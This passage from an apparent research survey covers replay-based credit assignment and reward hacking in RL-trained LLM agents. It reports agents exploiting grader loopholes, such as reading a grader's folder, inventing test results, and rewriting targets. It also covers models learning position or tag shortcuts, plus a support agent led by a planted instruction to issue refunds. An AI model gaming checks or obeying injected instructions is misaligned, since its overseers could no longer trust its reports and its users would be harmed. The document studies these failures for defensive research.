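The original analysis compared the judge scores and the ratios with one shuffled copy of each and found no detectable advantage for either. The current version of the paper keeps that result and adds a test against 10,000 shuffles, which the judge scores pass (p = 0.0024, corrected for testing two signals) and the ratios don't (p = 0.31). The claim that no signal beats chance is therefore too strong. The judge scores show a weak positive alignment, and the audit detected none for the other two signals.

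Zhang planned the new test after seeing the original results, which weakens the evidence somewhat. But the new test is more sensitive. In simulations with a real association of about 0.4, it detected the association in roughly 90% of datasets, compared with 56% to 61% for the original test. Neither test shows why the judge's ranking matches. The judge may simply rank certain kinds of action, or certain stages of a run, higher, and these may tend to matter more.

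The probability ratios mostly follow how predictable an action is. The median rank correlation between the ratios and the policy's confidence was 0.86, partly because each ratio is calculated from the action's probability. In one run, the agent looped and picked up the same cloth four times. Zhang replayed three of these pick-ups. The agent had given each of the three a probability of at least 0.9998, and they got the highest ratios in the printed excerpt. Their measured effects were +33, −17 and +25 points.

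### How reliable is the replay itself?

Those three effects are very noisy. The +25-point effect comes from one success in three reruns of the original action and one in 12 runs of the alternatives. All 15 runs failed in 1,184 of the 1,768 steps, which rules out only effects larger than about 63 points.

Small counts can also make steps look important. With this design, the measured effect is zero only when the original action accounts for exactly one fifth of the successes, so a single success in 15 runs always produces a nonzero effect. Zhang found nonzero effects at 540 steps, or 30.5%, but about 537 would be expected if each step's outcomes were randomly assigned to the five actions, so this result is not evidence that 30.5% of steps mattered.

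Noise in the replays also makes alignment look weaker than it is. In a simulation of the three-run design, a true rank correlation averaging 0.245 appeared as 0.127. If the simulation's assumptions hold, the true correlation behind the judge's 0.114 might therefore be about twice as high.

Zhang then replayed 172 of the steps with 16 runs per action, and repeated the replays with new random seeds. The sizes of the effects agreed fairly well between the two rounds, with a linear correlation of 0.74, but the rank correlation was only 0.33. A few steps with large effects probably dominate the linear correlation, while the order of the many steps near zero is mostly noise. Agreement was better within single runs, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 in the 29 runs (of 43) where it could be calculated. An auditor who doesn't repeat the replays may mistake replay noise for scorer error.

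### Using scores to choose where to intervene

A score might still help find the step where a failed run can be rescued. In each of 30 failed runs, Zhang replaced the action at the lowest-scoring of four steps with the alternative that had succeeded most often in the first round of replays. The success rates below come from the second round.

| How the step was chosen | Success with original action | Success with chosen alternative |
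|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 1.7% | 10.2% |
| Lowest probability ratio | 1.7% | 10.2% |
| Lowest judge score | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| At random | 3.8% | 6.9% |

Changing the action at the step with the lowest confidence or ratio raised success by 8.5 points, with an adjusted interval from 0.6 to 20.6. To test whether these signals find the right step, the proper comparison is with changing a random step and using the same rule to choose the alternative. The advantage over that baseline is 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so it remains unclear whether the signals help. The matching results for confidence and the ratios aren't independent either, since both were lowest at the same step in 23 of the 30 runs.

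The judge's advantage over choosing a random step is 3.5 points, with an interval from 0 to 9.0. The judge can give only three scores, and steps tied for the lowest score in 27 of the 30 runs. Zhang's rule chose the earliest tied step in those runs, so the preference for early steps may explain as much of the advantage as the judge's scores do.

Zhang also trained policies on the judge scores, on the ratios, and on shuffled and inverted versions. The results were inconclusive. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 8 to 36 points, depending on the comparison. The number of training updates per round also ranged from 8 to 112 across the signals, because steps with a score of zero dropped out. All of this comes from one simulated environment, and mainly from one small model.

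### Finding the step that caused a failure

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses replay to locate the cause of a failure. The software supports five interventions on a step:

- draw the action again from the same policy
- force a particular action
- replace the tool's reply
- edit the history the agent sees
- switch to a different model from that step on

Suppose a support agent reads a customer message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls `issue_refund` and writes a confirmation. The call causes the harm, but it only carries out the agent's earlier decision.

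Resampling one step and running forward also resamples every later choice, so it doesn't isolate the decision. When the harmless lookup is resampled, the agent gets another chance to refuse the refund, so the lookup seems to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, and calls it the point of commitment. Suppose that resampling either the lookup or the decision cuts wrongful refunds from 100% to 40%, while resampling the call that follows cuts them only to 98%. The decision is then the point of commitment, as long as the call's two-point effect isn't statistically significant. With enough runs, that effect would become significant and the rule would select the call instead. Requiring a minimum effect size would prevent this.

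In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the later step lowers it to 30%, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, even though redrawing both steps lowers the failure rate by only 0.91.

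The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It averages a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be fixed at their original, bad actions. Let $v(S)$ be the failure rate when the steps in $S$ keep those actions and the agent redraws the others. The earlier step's share is then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.30) = 0.455$$

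The later step gets the same share, and the two add up to 0.91. With many steps there are too many orders to try, so the software samples them. It estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. These tests used artificial systems with known causes, so they show that the calculation works but not that it finds the right step in a real agent's run.

Shah cites the low accuracy of LLM judges as a reason to use replay. The best judges correctly named the decisive step about 14% of the time on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems. Gemini 3 Flash's results at finding the first error in AgentProcessBench suggest that newer judges may do much better, though that benchmark has different tasks and includes successful runs.

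### Conditions for a valid replay

A replay is informative only if the restored environment behaves as the original did. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested whether it does in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that agents control by writing code. They took all 71 failed runs from a collection made with GPT-4o and reran the recorded code without calling the model. One setup used only the declared settings, including a fixed random seed. The other also reset the random number generator before every interaction. A run counted only if it matched twice in the same setup.

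| What had to match the original | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and success verdict | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and success verdict | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Success verdict only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Randomness explains most of the gap in the top row, but much of that randomness is harmless. With the declared settings, 25 runs first differed in text about when a login token expired, and at least 24 of these still reached the same database contents and verdict. In four other runs, the stored data differed, although the printed output and the verdict matched.

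Even a replay that passes all three checks can leave out state that matters later. Liu and Lu took a run that passed under both setups and added code that logged out with the current login token and then used an older one. Under the declared settings, the older token still worked. With the generator reset each time, the two tokens were identical, so logging out cancelled both and the app rejected the next request. An auditor who substituted an action at that point could mistake the rejection for an effect of the new action. In a separate check on a simulated file system, a copy that kept only the visible files lost the agent's current folder, and the next command created a file in the wrong place.

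The success test needs checking as well. Ten runs showed a false mismatch because the database was exported after AppWorld's success checker ran, when the export read from a different database. Exporting from the original database fixed all ten. A success test can also be too narrow. If it checks only that the budget review was moved, replay will show no effect from an email that tells the guests the wrong time.

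A sensible control is to restore a run, change nothing and let the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, propose that researchers report such a control before they interpret any edit. The restored runs should either reproduce the original exactly or give similar results on average, within a margin set in advance. Exact reproduction may be impossible with hosted models, whose answers can vary even at the most deterministic setting. Shah attributes this to rounding differences that depend on how the provider groups requests. Agreement on average is enough to estimate the effect $A_t$, which requires only the same starting state and comparable random draws afterwards.

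### Cost and irreversible actions

Zhang's two rounds of replays used a small model and took 27,520 runs, 82 million tokens and 28 hours on an A100 graphics processor, or 160 runs and about ten minutes for each of the 172 steps. Even so, only three steps had an effect clearly different from zero in the second round. If the agent succeeds about half the time, an interval of ±10 points requires roughly 120 runs of the original action and 480 of the alternatives. Replay is therefore better suited to a sample of steps, such as those a scorer rates highest, than to every step in a training set.

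Some steps have too few alternatives to test. Qwen2.5-7B did not produce four different valid alternatives within the sampling limit at 13% of the steps that Zhang tried to replay, and Llama-3.1-8B did not at 27%. With Qwen, the excluded steps tended to be the ones where the policy was most confident, and a score based on probability tends to favour those same steps.

Real tools limit replay further because some of their effects can't be undone. An auditor can restore a calendar from a backup but can't unsend the notifications to the guests. Payments and messages to customers pose the same problem. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real ones with side effects out of scope. To replay actions that can't be undone, an auditor needs a test copy of the service, and the measured effect is only as accurate as the copy. Without one, the auditor can safely replay a step only if neither the alternatives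 nor anything the agent might do afterwards has a lasting effect outside the test.

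## What agents learn when a cue is tied to reward

Replaying a step measures what it contributes to one run, but not what a policy learns from thousands of rewarded runs. To study the latter, researchers plant a cue they know is irrelevant, train a policy, and compare its behaviour with and without the cue. They can plant the cue in the training tasks, in which case the reward may still be correct throughout, or in the scorer.

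### A tag that triggers needless searches

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems. The model could search the web or run Python. It earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever tools it used. In each training run, the researchers tagged every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged.

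Yang and colleagues added three tags to the factual questions: a source line containing `WEB_INDEX_742`, the word `REFERENCE`, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. After training, they gave the model mathematics problems with and without a tag. The problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems that was new to the model. The table shows how often the model searched the web.

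| Tag used in training | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `WEB_INDEX_742` | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| `REFERENCE` | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

The largest effect is 39.2 percentage points, for `WEB_INDEX_742` on GSM8K. When the model had trained on the same questions without tags, adding a tag at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 points.

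The reward contained no errors here. Searching helps with factual questions, and training raised accuracy on them from about 25% to 55%. But the tagged questions in training were all factual, with no tagged mathematics problems among them, so the rules "search when the question is factual" and "search when there is a tag" earned the same reward.

The `WEB_INDEX_742` tag barely affected accuracy. The model solved 83.0% of the tagged GSM8K problems and 84.4% of the untagged ones. The answer-tag instruction reduced it more, with 81.6% correct on tagged problems and 93.4% on untagged ones.

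Rewarding only final answers can also increase tool use in general. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that such training raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool-calling turns from 2.2 to 6.8 without any planted cue. Comparing prompts with and without a tag could miss this increase, because it may affect both equally.

### When the tag has no effect

Yang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They tagged the mathematics problems with text that suggests code, such as a notebook cell header or the first line of a Python script, then counted Python calls on factual questions. The largest difference between tagged and untagged questions was 5.2 points, for the script line. A model trained without tags already showed a 4.1-point difference on the same questions, so training with tags added almost nothing.

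The paper's explanation is that a policy forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. During training, validation accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on mathematics. With only two tools compared, other differences between them could also explain the result. The shortcut may depend on how much a tool adds to the reward. Searching often turned a wrong factual answer into a right one, so GRPO would tend to reinforce it. If Python seldom changed whether an answer was right, there was little to reinforce, even if the model already used Python well.

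Yang and colleagues ran a control with swapped cues to test whether the tag's meaning matters. With the code tags on factual questions, the tag raised needless searches on mathematics problems by at most 3.5 points. With the search tags on mathematics problems, Python calls on factual questions did not clearly increase. They conclude that the shortcut is much stronger when the tag suggests the tool. The answer-tag instruction fits this conclusion less well because it concerns only the format of the answer, though they argue that the format is common in systems that retrieve documents. It is also the only tag that comes after the question and the only one that tells the model to do something, so the tags differ in more than meaning.

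They then varied how reliably the answer-tag instruction predicted a factual question.

| Share of tagged training questions that were factual | Effect on searches, DeepMath | Effect on searches, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 points | +9.5 points |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect almost vanishes between 80% and 70%. Each row comes from one run with one random seed, so the drop could be this sharp partly by chance. Training also lasted only 30 steps of 64 questions, or about two passes through the data, and a weaker correlation might have an effect with more training. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat 70% as a safe level. The main result is better supported because it appeared with three different tags, though all were tested on the same 7-billion-parameter model.

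### A penalty for unnecessary calls

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-5 Nano, assess every tool call during training. The judge received the question, the type of tool and the tool's input. It had to call the use necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, which excludes trivial arithmetic and double-checking. The reward became

$$R = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5\,u$$

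where $r_{\text{task}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the number of calls that the judge considered unnecessary. A correct answer after one unnecessary call scores 0.5. After two it scores 0, the same as a wrong answer without any calls, and after three it scores less than that wrong answer. Necessary calls earn no bonus, so the policy can't raise its score just by making more of them.

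With this penalty, the search rate on mathematics problems was at most 0.3% with or without a tag, and the tag's effect was 0.0 to 0.3 points. Accuracy on tagged GSM8K problems was about 92% for all three tags, compared with 82% to 86% without the penalty.

These results don't show whether the models trained with the penalty still searched when they needed to. Yang and colleagues report neither search rates nor accuracy on factual questions for those models. A model that had stopped searching altogether would produce the same near-zero rates on mathematics.

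The training data makes this a serious possibility. Every tagged question was factual, so there were no searches on tagged mathematics problems for the judge to penalise. The improvement must have carried over from penalties on other calls. Some of these may have been searches on untagged mathematics problems, but the policies trained without the penalty rarely made such searches at test time. Others may have been calls on factual questions, where the judge's standard can easily lead to mistakes because a "competent model" may know a fact that a 7-billion-parameter model has to look up.

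*SAAS* (2026) addresses the same difficulty and argues that whether a search is useful depends on the current policy as well as the question. Its method penalises every search on questions the policy can answer from memory. On other questions, it penalises only searches beyond the number in the shortest successful run. A similar problem arises without training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that prompts meant to discourage unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones.

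It is also unclear whether the judge's input included the tag. The judge's prompt contains the "original question", but Yang and colleagues don't say whether they removed the tag first. If they didn't, `WEB_INDEX_742` might have made the judge more likely to accept a search, just as false dates and sources influenced the judges of text answers. In the main experiment, only factual questions had tags, so this would have protected searches on those questions from the penalty. With tagged mathematics problems in the training data, the judge could have accepted the searches that the penalty was meant to stop. A developer can remove known tags from the judge's input, but unknown cues would remain.

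### When the correct answer is always A

A clear example of models learning the wrong rule from a correct reward comes from multiple-choice questions. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned GSM8K problems into questions with four options. They made two versions of the 1,266 training questions, one with the correct answer always at option A and one with its position varied. They trained ten models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO, then tested them on 135 new questions with the positions shuffled.

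Many of the models learned to choose A when the correct answer was always at A during training, even though only correct answers earned the correctness reward. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% of the test questions correctly after training with varied positions, but only 26% after training with the answer always at A, when it chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31% under the same change, and it chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly didn't learn the shortcut but Llama 3.1-8B did, so size alone doesn't explain which models learned it.

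Some models could still do the mathematics. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a price difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. An LLM judge found that this model's reasoning and answer did not match in 66% of its responses, compared with 6% after training with varied positions. A stricter check, which only compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, gave rates of 19% and 0%.

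The shortcut also carried over to unrelated questions. On 50 questions about subjects such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time instead of 27%. On a question about choosing a career, it picked "earning money by killing people" in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and in none when it was option B. Another 200 training steps with varied positions lowered the 84% rate only to 70%.

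The order of training may have made the shortcut easier to learn. In the first stage, the models had to answer with a letter without writing out their reasoning, which makes the problems harder to solve and favors guessing by position. An agent that reasons from the start might be less likely to learn the shortcut.

An agent could make the same mistake in tool use. If the right tool always comes first in a training set's catalogue, the agent can earn full marks by choosing the first tool every time. Unlike the faults in the partial-credit rules, this one would not appear in the reward code, but an auditor could find it by counting how often the right tool appears in each position. Shuffling the catalogue would remove the pattern.

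### Planting the cue in the scorer

A cue can also enter through the scorer. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on an LLM judge's scores plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer contained a planted feature. The feature was particular words, a phrase of blessing, a fixed format or praise of the answer itself. The researchers kept the bonus separate from the judge's score so they could see when training began to favour the feature over quality.

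The experiments tested each of the four features on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In the other two it didn't, perhaps because it almost never produced the feature by chance. Exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was more positively associated with good answers in the first 60 steps, with an odds ratio of 1.02 in the fastest run and 0.53 in the slowest. Six runs are too few for a firm rule, but the pattern suggests that if successful plans tend to have more calls from the start, a policy may discover early that the scorer rewards extra calls.

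The effect of a rewarded cue also depends on what it makes the policy do. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on decimal sums with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With "Certainly", the policy put the word at the start and still did mostly correct arithmetic, so its true accuracy rose but levelled off lower than under normal training. With "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. The policy had no Python tool, but it learned to imitate a tool call and its reply by writing something that looked like code, followed by an output block with an invented number.

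Another checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the correct number. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every answer, which left the policy little to learn from. A reward that gives nearly full marks to a call with one wrong argument might have a similar but weaker effect.

Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's initial error rate didn't predict the outcome. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first, because the policy learned to produce the kind it accepted. Moderate random errors mostly slowed training, since there was no pattern to exploit.

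### Does the training method matter?

Developers can also train a policy on collected examples without reinforcement learning. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of doing this. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce good answers. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains it to favour the better answer in each pair, without a separate reward model. KTO trains it on answers individually marked as good or bad.

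They planted a spurious pattern in 10% or 90% of the training examples and trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives the three models' average accuracy at 10% and then at 90%. It leaves out two instruction-following tasks on which accuracy was close to zero in most cases.

| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, good answers contain certain words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
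| Mathematics, correct results lie between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Document questions, good answers contain certain words | 47% → 47% | 31% → 31% | 31% → 31% |
| Document questions, good answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Document questions, evidence comes late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
| Document questions, good answers are all "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |
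| Instructions, good answers use a tiny vocabulary | 39% → 33% | 40% → 37% | 38% → 40% |

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. SFT was more accurate on most of the document tasks, and the other two methods were more accurate on mathematics. The change in accuracy between the 10% and 90% settings is a better measure of robustness, and DPO was the most stable by that measure, losing at most about three points. SFT lost 36 points when most good answers were "no answer". The many no-call examples in Glaive might carry a similar risk.

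DPO's stability may partly reflect training that changed the models less, which would have left them less able to learn a shortcut. The DPO runs made one pass through the data, while the SFT runs made three at a learning rate almost seven times as high. Comparing each model's accuracy before and after training would help show how much of the stability comes from this difference. None of the tasks involved tool calls.

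### Shortcuts that released models take

These experiments use small models and planted cues. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) instead measured how often 13 released models took shortcuts available in realistic tool-use tasks. In one task, an agent had to extract identifiers from a large log file, but a nearby folder meant for the grader already contained them. In another, an agent could invent a model's test results because the visible checker verified only the report's format.

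The share of runs with a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. On harder versions of the tasks, the rates rose to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. The tests used only 40 task instances per model outside the longer chains, so small differences between models mean little. Newer models may behave differently.

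Thaman changed the environment by restricting access to the grader's files, protecting the checking code and requiring evidence that each step had taken place. Shortcuts fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while task success stayed at about 83%.

### Checking some of the responses more carefully

A stronger check, such as running a full set of tests or executing a plan in a copy of the real service, may catch the policy using a loophole that nobody has noticed. If the check takes too many resources to run on every response, the developer has to decide which responses to check and how to change the reward of those that fail. Li, Wang and colleagues studied both decisions for GRPO in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026).

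The experiments used two programming environments, each with a known loophole. In the LeetCode environment, a response can define its own test function, which the ordinary grader then runs. In Countdown-Code, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can change the target in its own file. A response counts as a hack if it passes the ordinary check but fails a stronger one. Training started from models that already hacked in about a quarter of their responses.

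Correcting a caught hack's reward to match that of an ordinary failure may teach the policy nothing in GRPO. Suppose that in a LeetCode group of 16 responses, four hacks score 3.5 and twelve failures score 0.5. The average is 1.25, so each hack is 2.25 above it and training makes hacks more likely. If the correction lowers all four hacks to 0.5, every response has the same score and the group has no effect on the policy.

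Li, Wang and colleagues instead give a caught hack the reward

$$c = 2b - a$$

where $a$ is the reward for passing and $b$ is the reward for failing. In this example $c$ is −2.5 and the group's average becomes −0.25. Each hack is now 2.25 below the average, so training pushes against hacks as strongly as it would have pushed towards them.

The choice of responses to check also follows from how GRPO works. After the usual division by the spread of scores, a passing response in a group of $K$ with $k$ passes has an advantage of

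$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

if all the failures have the same score. With 16 responses, the advantage is 3.75 for a lone pass, 1.68 when four pass and 0.56 when twelve pass. An undetected hack therefore gets the most reinforcement when few others in its group pass. The method checks every passing response in the groups with the fewest passes, then moves on to groups with more, until it has used its budget. The budget is a fixed share of all passing responses, 33% in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code.

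The table gives the LeetCode results over the last 10 of 40 training steps. The ranges cover three random seeds, and all the checking methods use the same penalty and budget rule.

| Which passing responses the strong check covers | Hacks among all responses | Strong checks used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None (one seed) | 53% | 0 |
| Random single responses | 46–56% | about 2,650 on average |
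| Random groups | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 0.0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

The targeted method needed about half as many checks because fewer responses passed once the hacks were gone. The penalty mattered as much as the targeting. In a variant that checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, treating caught hacks as ordinary failures left the hack rate at 46%, while the stronger penalty reduced it to 0.04%.

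In Countdown-Code, the method reduced hacks to 0.08% in the run where checking random groups left them at 50%. Its accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points of a method that checked every passing response, and it used 28% as many checks. Two other methods scaled up their corrections to match, on average, those of a full check. They also suppressed most hacking, but their accuracy was 6 to 12 points lower. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the randomness of these corrections and to how the methods spread their checks.

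Checking too few responses can let hacking persist. In LeetCode, checking 20% of passing responses still kept hacks below 0.3%, but at 10% they made up 40% and 45% of responses in two runs. A developer can often predict whether hacking will persist by taking a sample of responses before training continues and calculating whether the sum of the hacks' corrected advantages is positive or negative. The sign gave the correct prediction in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the researchers had recorded a prediction in advance.

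The experiments used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and lasted only 40 steps, so hacking might return with more training. The stronger checks were easy to run and reliable, and the budget was an experimental choice. If a check were unreliable, the policy could learn to exploit its blind spots instead.

For tool-use plans, the simple check might cover only tool names and argument keys, which are correct in Plan B's first call. The strong check runs the plan on a test calendar and shows that the wrong meeting moved. With rewards of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, Plan B would then get −1. To catch the needless searches that Yang and colleagues found, the strong check would also have to test whether the agent needed each call.

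## What theory says an audit can and cannot establish

An auditor who finds that a scorer relies on a spurious cue will usually want to remove that reliance, for example by deducting points for each extra call. Rescoring the audit plans can confirm that the reliance is gone, but it can't show that a policy trained on the corrected scorer will act better, because training may push the policy towards a different cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) names this shift and proves that no measure computed on a fixed audit set can rule it out.

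### A penalty on calls that favours confident comments

The theory separates the true reward $R(x,y)$, which is what the developer wants, from the scorer's reward $\tilde R(x,y)$, which is what training uses. Training starts from a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from that policy. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective is

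$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\tilde R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies each plan's starting share by a factor that grows with its score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

In a made-up example, $\beta$ is set so that each extra point doubles a plan's weight. The true reward is 1 if the right meeting moves and 0 otherwise. The scorer gives one point for the right meeting, one for an extra call and one for a confident comment. Before training, the agent writes two kinds of plan equally often.

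| Plan | Original score | Share after training | Score with penalty | Share after training with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the meeting first, moves the right one, says "Done." | 2 | 67% | 1 | 50% |
| Skips the lookup, moves the wrong one, says "I checked carefully." | 1 | 33% | 1 | 50% |

With the original scorer, the weights are $2^2 = 4$ and $2^1 = 2$. The developer then notices the bonus for extra calls and deducts one point per extra call, which makes the scores equal. The policy now makes fewer extra calls, as intended. But confident comments rise from 33% to 50% of plans and success falls from 67% to 50%, because the bonus for extra calls, though a bias, had been offsetting the bonus for confidence.

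The lookup can be useful and still count as a spurious cue. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the request and the other measured features are known. Here, whether the plan moves the right meeting determines the true reward, so the lookup adds no further information about it. If the auditor didn't measure whether the plan moves the right meeting, the lookup could count as relevant.

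### Possible outcomes of a correction

The paper measures reliance by regression instead of by counterfactual pairs. It finds the weights $g_1, g_2, \dots$ with which the features $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ best predict the scores on the audit data. The standard correction for feature $i$ subtracts that feature's contribution:

$$M_i(\tilde R) = \tilde R - g_i\,\phi_i$$

Repeating the regression on the same data then always gives zero for feature $i$ and leaves the other weights unchanged. This result follows from the arithmetic, so it is not evidence that the change succeeded.

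What matters is how the policy $\pi'$, trained on the corrected scorer, differs from the policy $\pi$, trained on the original one:

$$\Delta J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[R] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R], \qquad \Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\phi_j] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi_j]$$

$\Delta J$ is the change in average true reward, and $\Delta_j$ is the change in the average of spurious feature $j$. The outcome depends on $\Delta J$ and on whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changes.

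| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection may occur because the penalty is too large or because the feature carries useful information that any penalty would remove. To tell these causes apart, the developer can retrain with only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction raises the true reward above its original level, the penalty was too large.

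The outcome can also depend on the audit data used to estimate $g_i$. Suppose a scorer rewards extra calls in long plans but penalises them in short ones. An auditor who tested long plans would add a penalty for calls, while one who tested short plans would add a bonus. In a simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, shifting the average of the targeted feature in the audit data changed the feature's estimated weight from −1.4 to 1.0. The outcome changed from contaminated success to harmful substitution, although the scorer and the starting policy were the same.

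### Why a fixed audit set can't tell the outcomes apart

Suppose the audit set contains every combination of extra call, confident comment and right meeting equally often. The developer applies the penalty from the example and trains four different agents. Each agent starts by writing two kinds of plan equally often, one with an extra call and one without. The arrows show how training on the original scorer compares with training on the corrected one.

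| Plan with an extra call | Plan without one | Success | Confident comments | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong meeting, plain comment | Right meeting, plain comment | 50% → 67% | 0% → 0% | Successful mitigation |
| Wrong meeting, plain comment | Right meeting, confident comment | 67% → 80% | 67% → 80% | Contaminated success |
| Right meeting, plain comment | Wrong meeting, confident comment | 67% → 50% | 33% → 50% | Harmful substitution |
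| Right meeting, plain comment | Wrong meeting, plain comment | 80% → 67% | 0% → 0% | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same audit set, with the same original scores, corrected scores, true rewards and features for every plan. Any accuracy, win rate, correlation or reliance calculated from these is therefore the same in every row, but the correction helps two of the agents and harms the other two.

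More generally, by the theorem, for any $\beta > 0$ there are four starting policies from which training on the corrected scorer leads to successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, respectively. The scorer, the correction, the true reward, the features and the audit distribution are the same in all four cases, so the joint distribution of original scores, corrected scores, true rewards and features on the audit data is the same too. An auditor who knew the true reward of every audit plan therefore still couldn't tell from the audit data which outcome training would produce.

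The paper's proof uses normally distributed features instead of two kinds of plan. The true reward is $\phi_3$, the scorer is $\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3$, and the correction removes $\phi_1$. If $\rho_{12}$ and $\rho_{13}$ are the correlations of $\phi_1$ with the other two features in the starting policy's responses, then

$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{\rho_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{\rho_{13}}{\beta}$$

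An auditor cannot infer either correlation from the audit data, where the three features are uncorrelated in every case. Removing the bonus for $\phi_1$ lowers the true reward if $\phi_1$ tends to accompany good responses from the starting policy, and raises it if $\phi_1$ tends to accompany bad ones.

The proof's example of substitution is odd, because $\rho_{12}$ is ½ and the second spurious feature becomes *less* common after the correction. The paper's definition counts any change in that feature as substitution, including a decrease. The example is easy to repair by setting $\rho_{12}$ to −½, which makes the feature more common, and the rest of the proof works as before.

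The theorem holds because the outcome depends on what the starting policy writes, and the audit set need not contain any information about that. The same reasoning applies to counterfactual audits. All four agents face the same scorer, so any edited plan would get the same score for each of them. Such an audit can establish that the scorer relies on a cue, but not that removing the reliance will help a particular agent.

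The theorem also shows only that misleading cases exist, not how common they are, so audit results can still be informative on average. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of text answers, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the performance of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with that of reinforcement learning. Zang and colleagues' audit also predicted training results fairly well.

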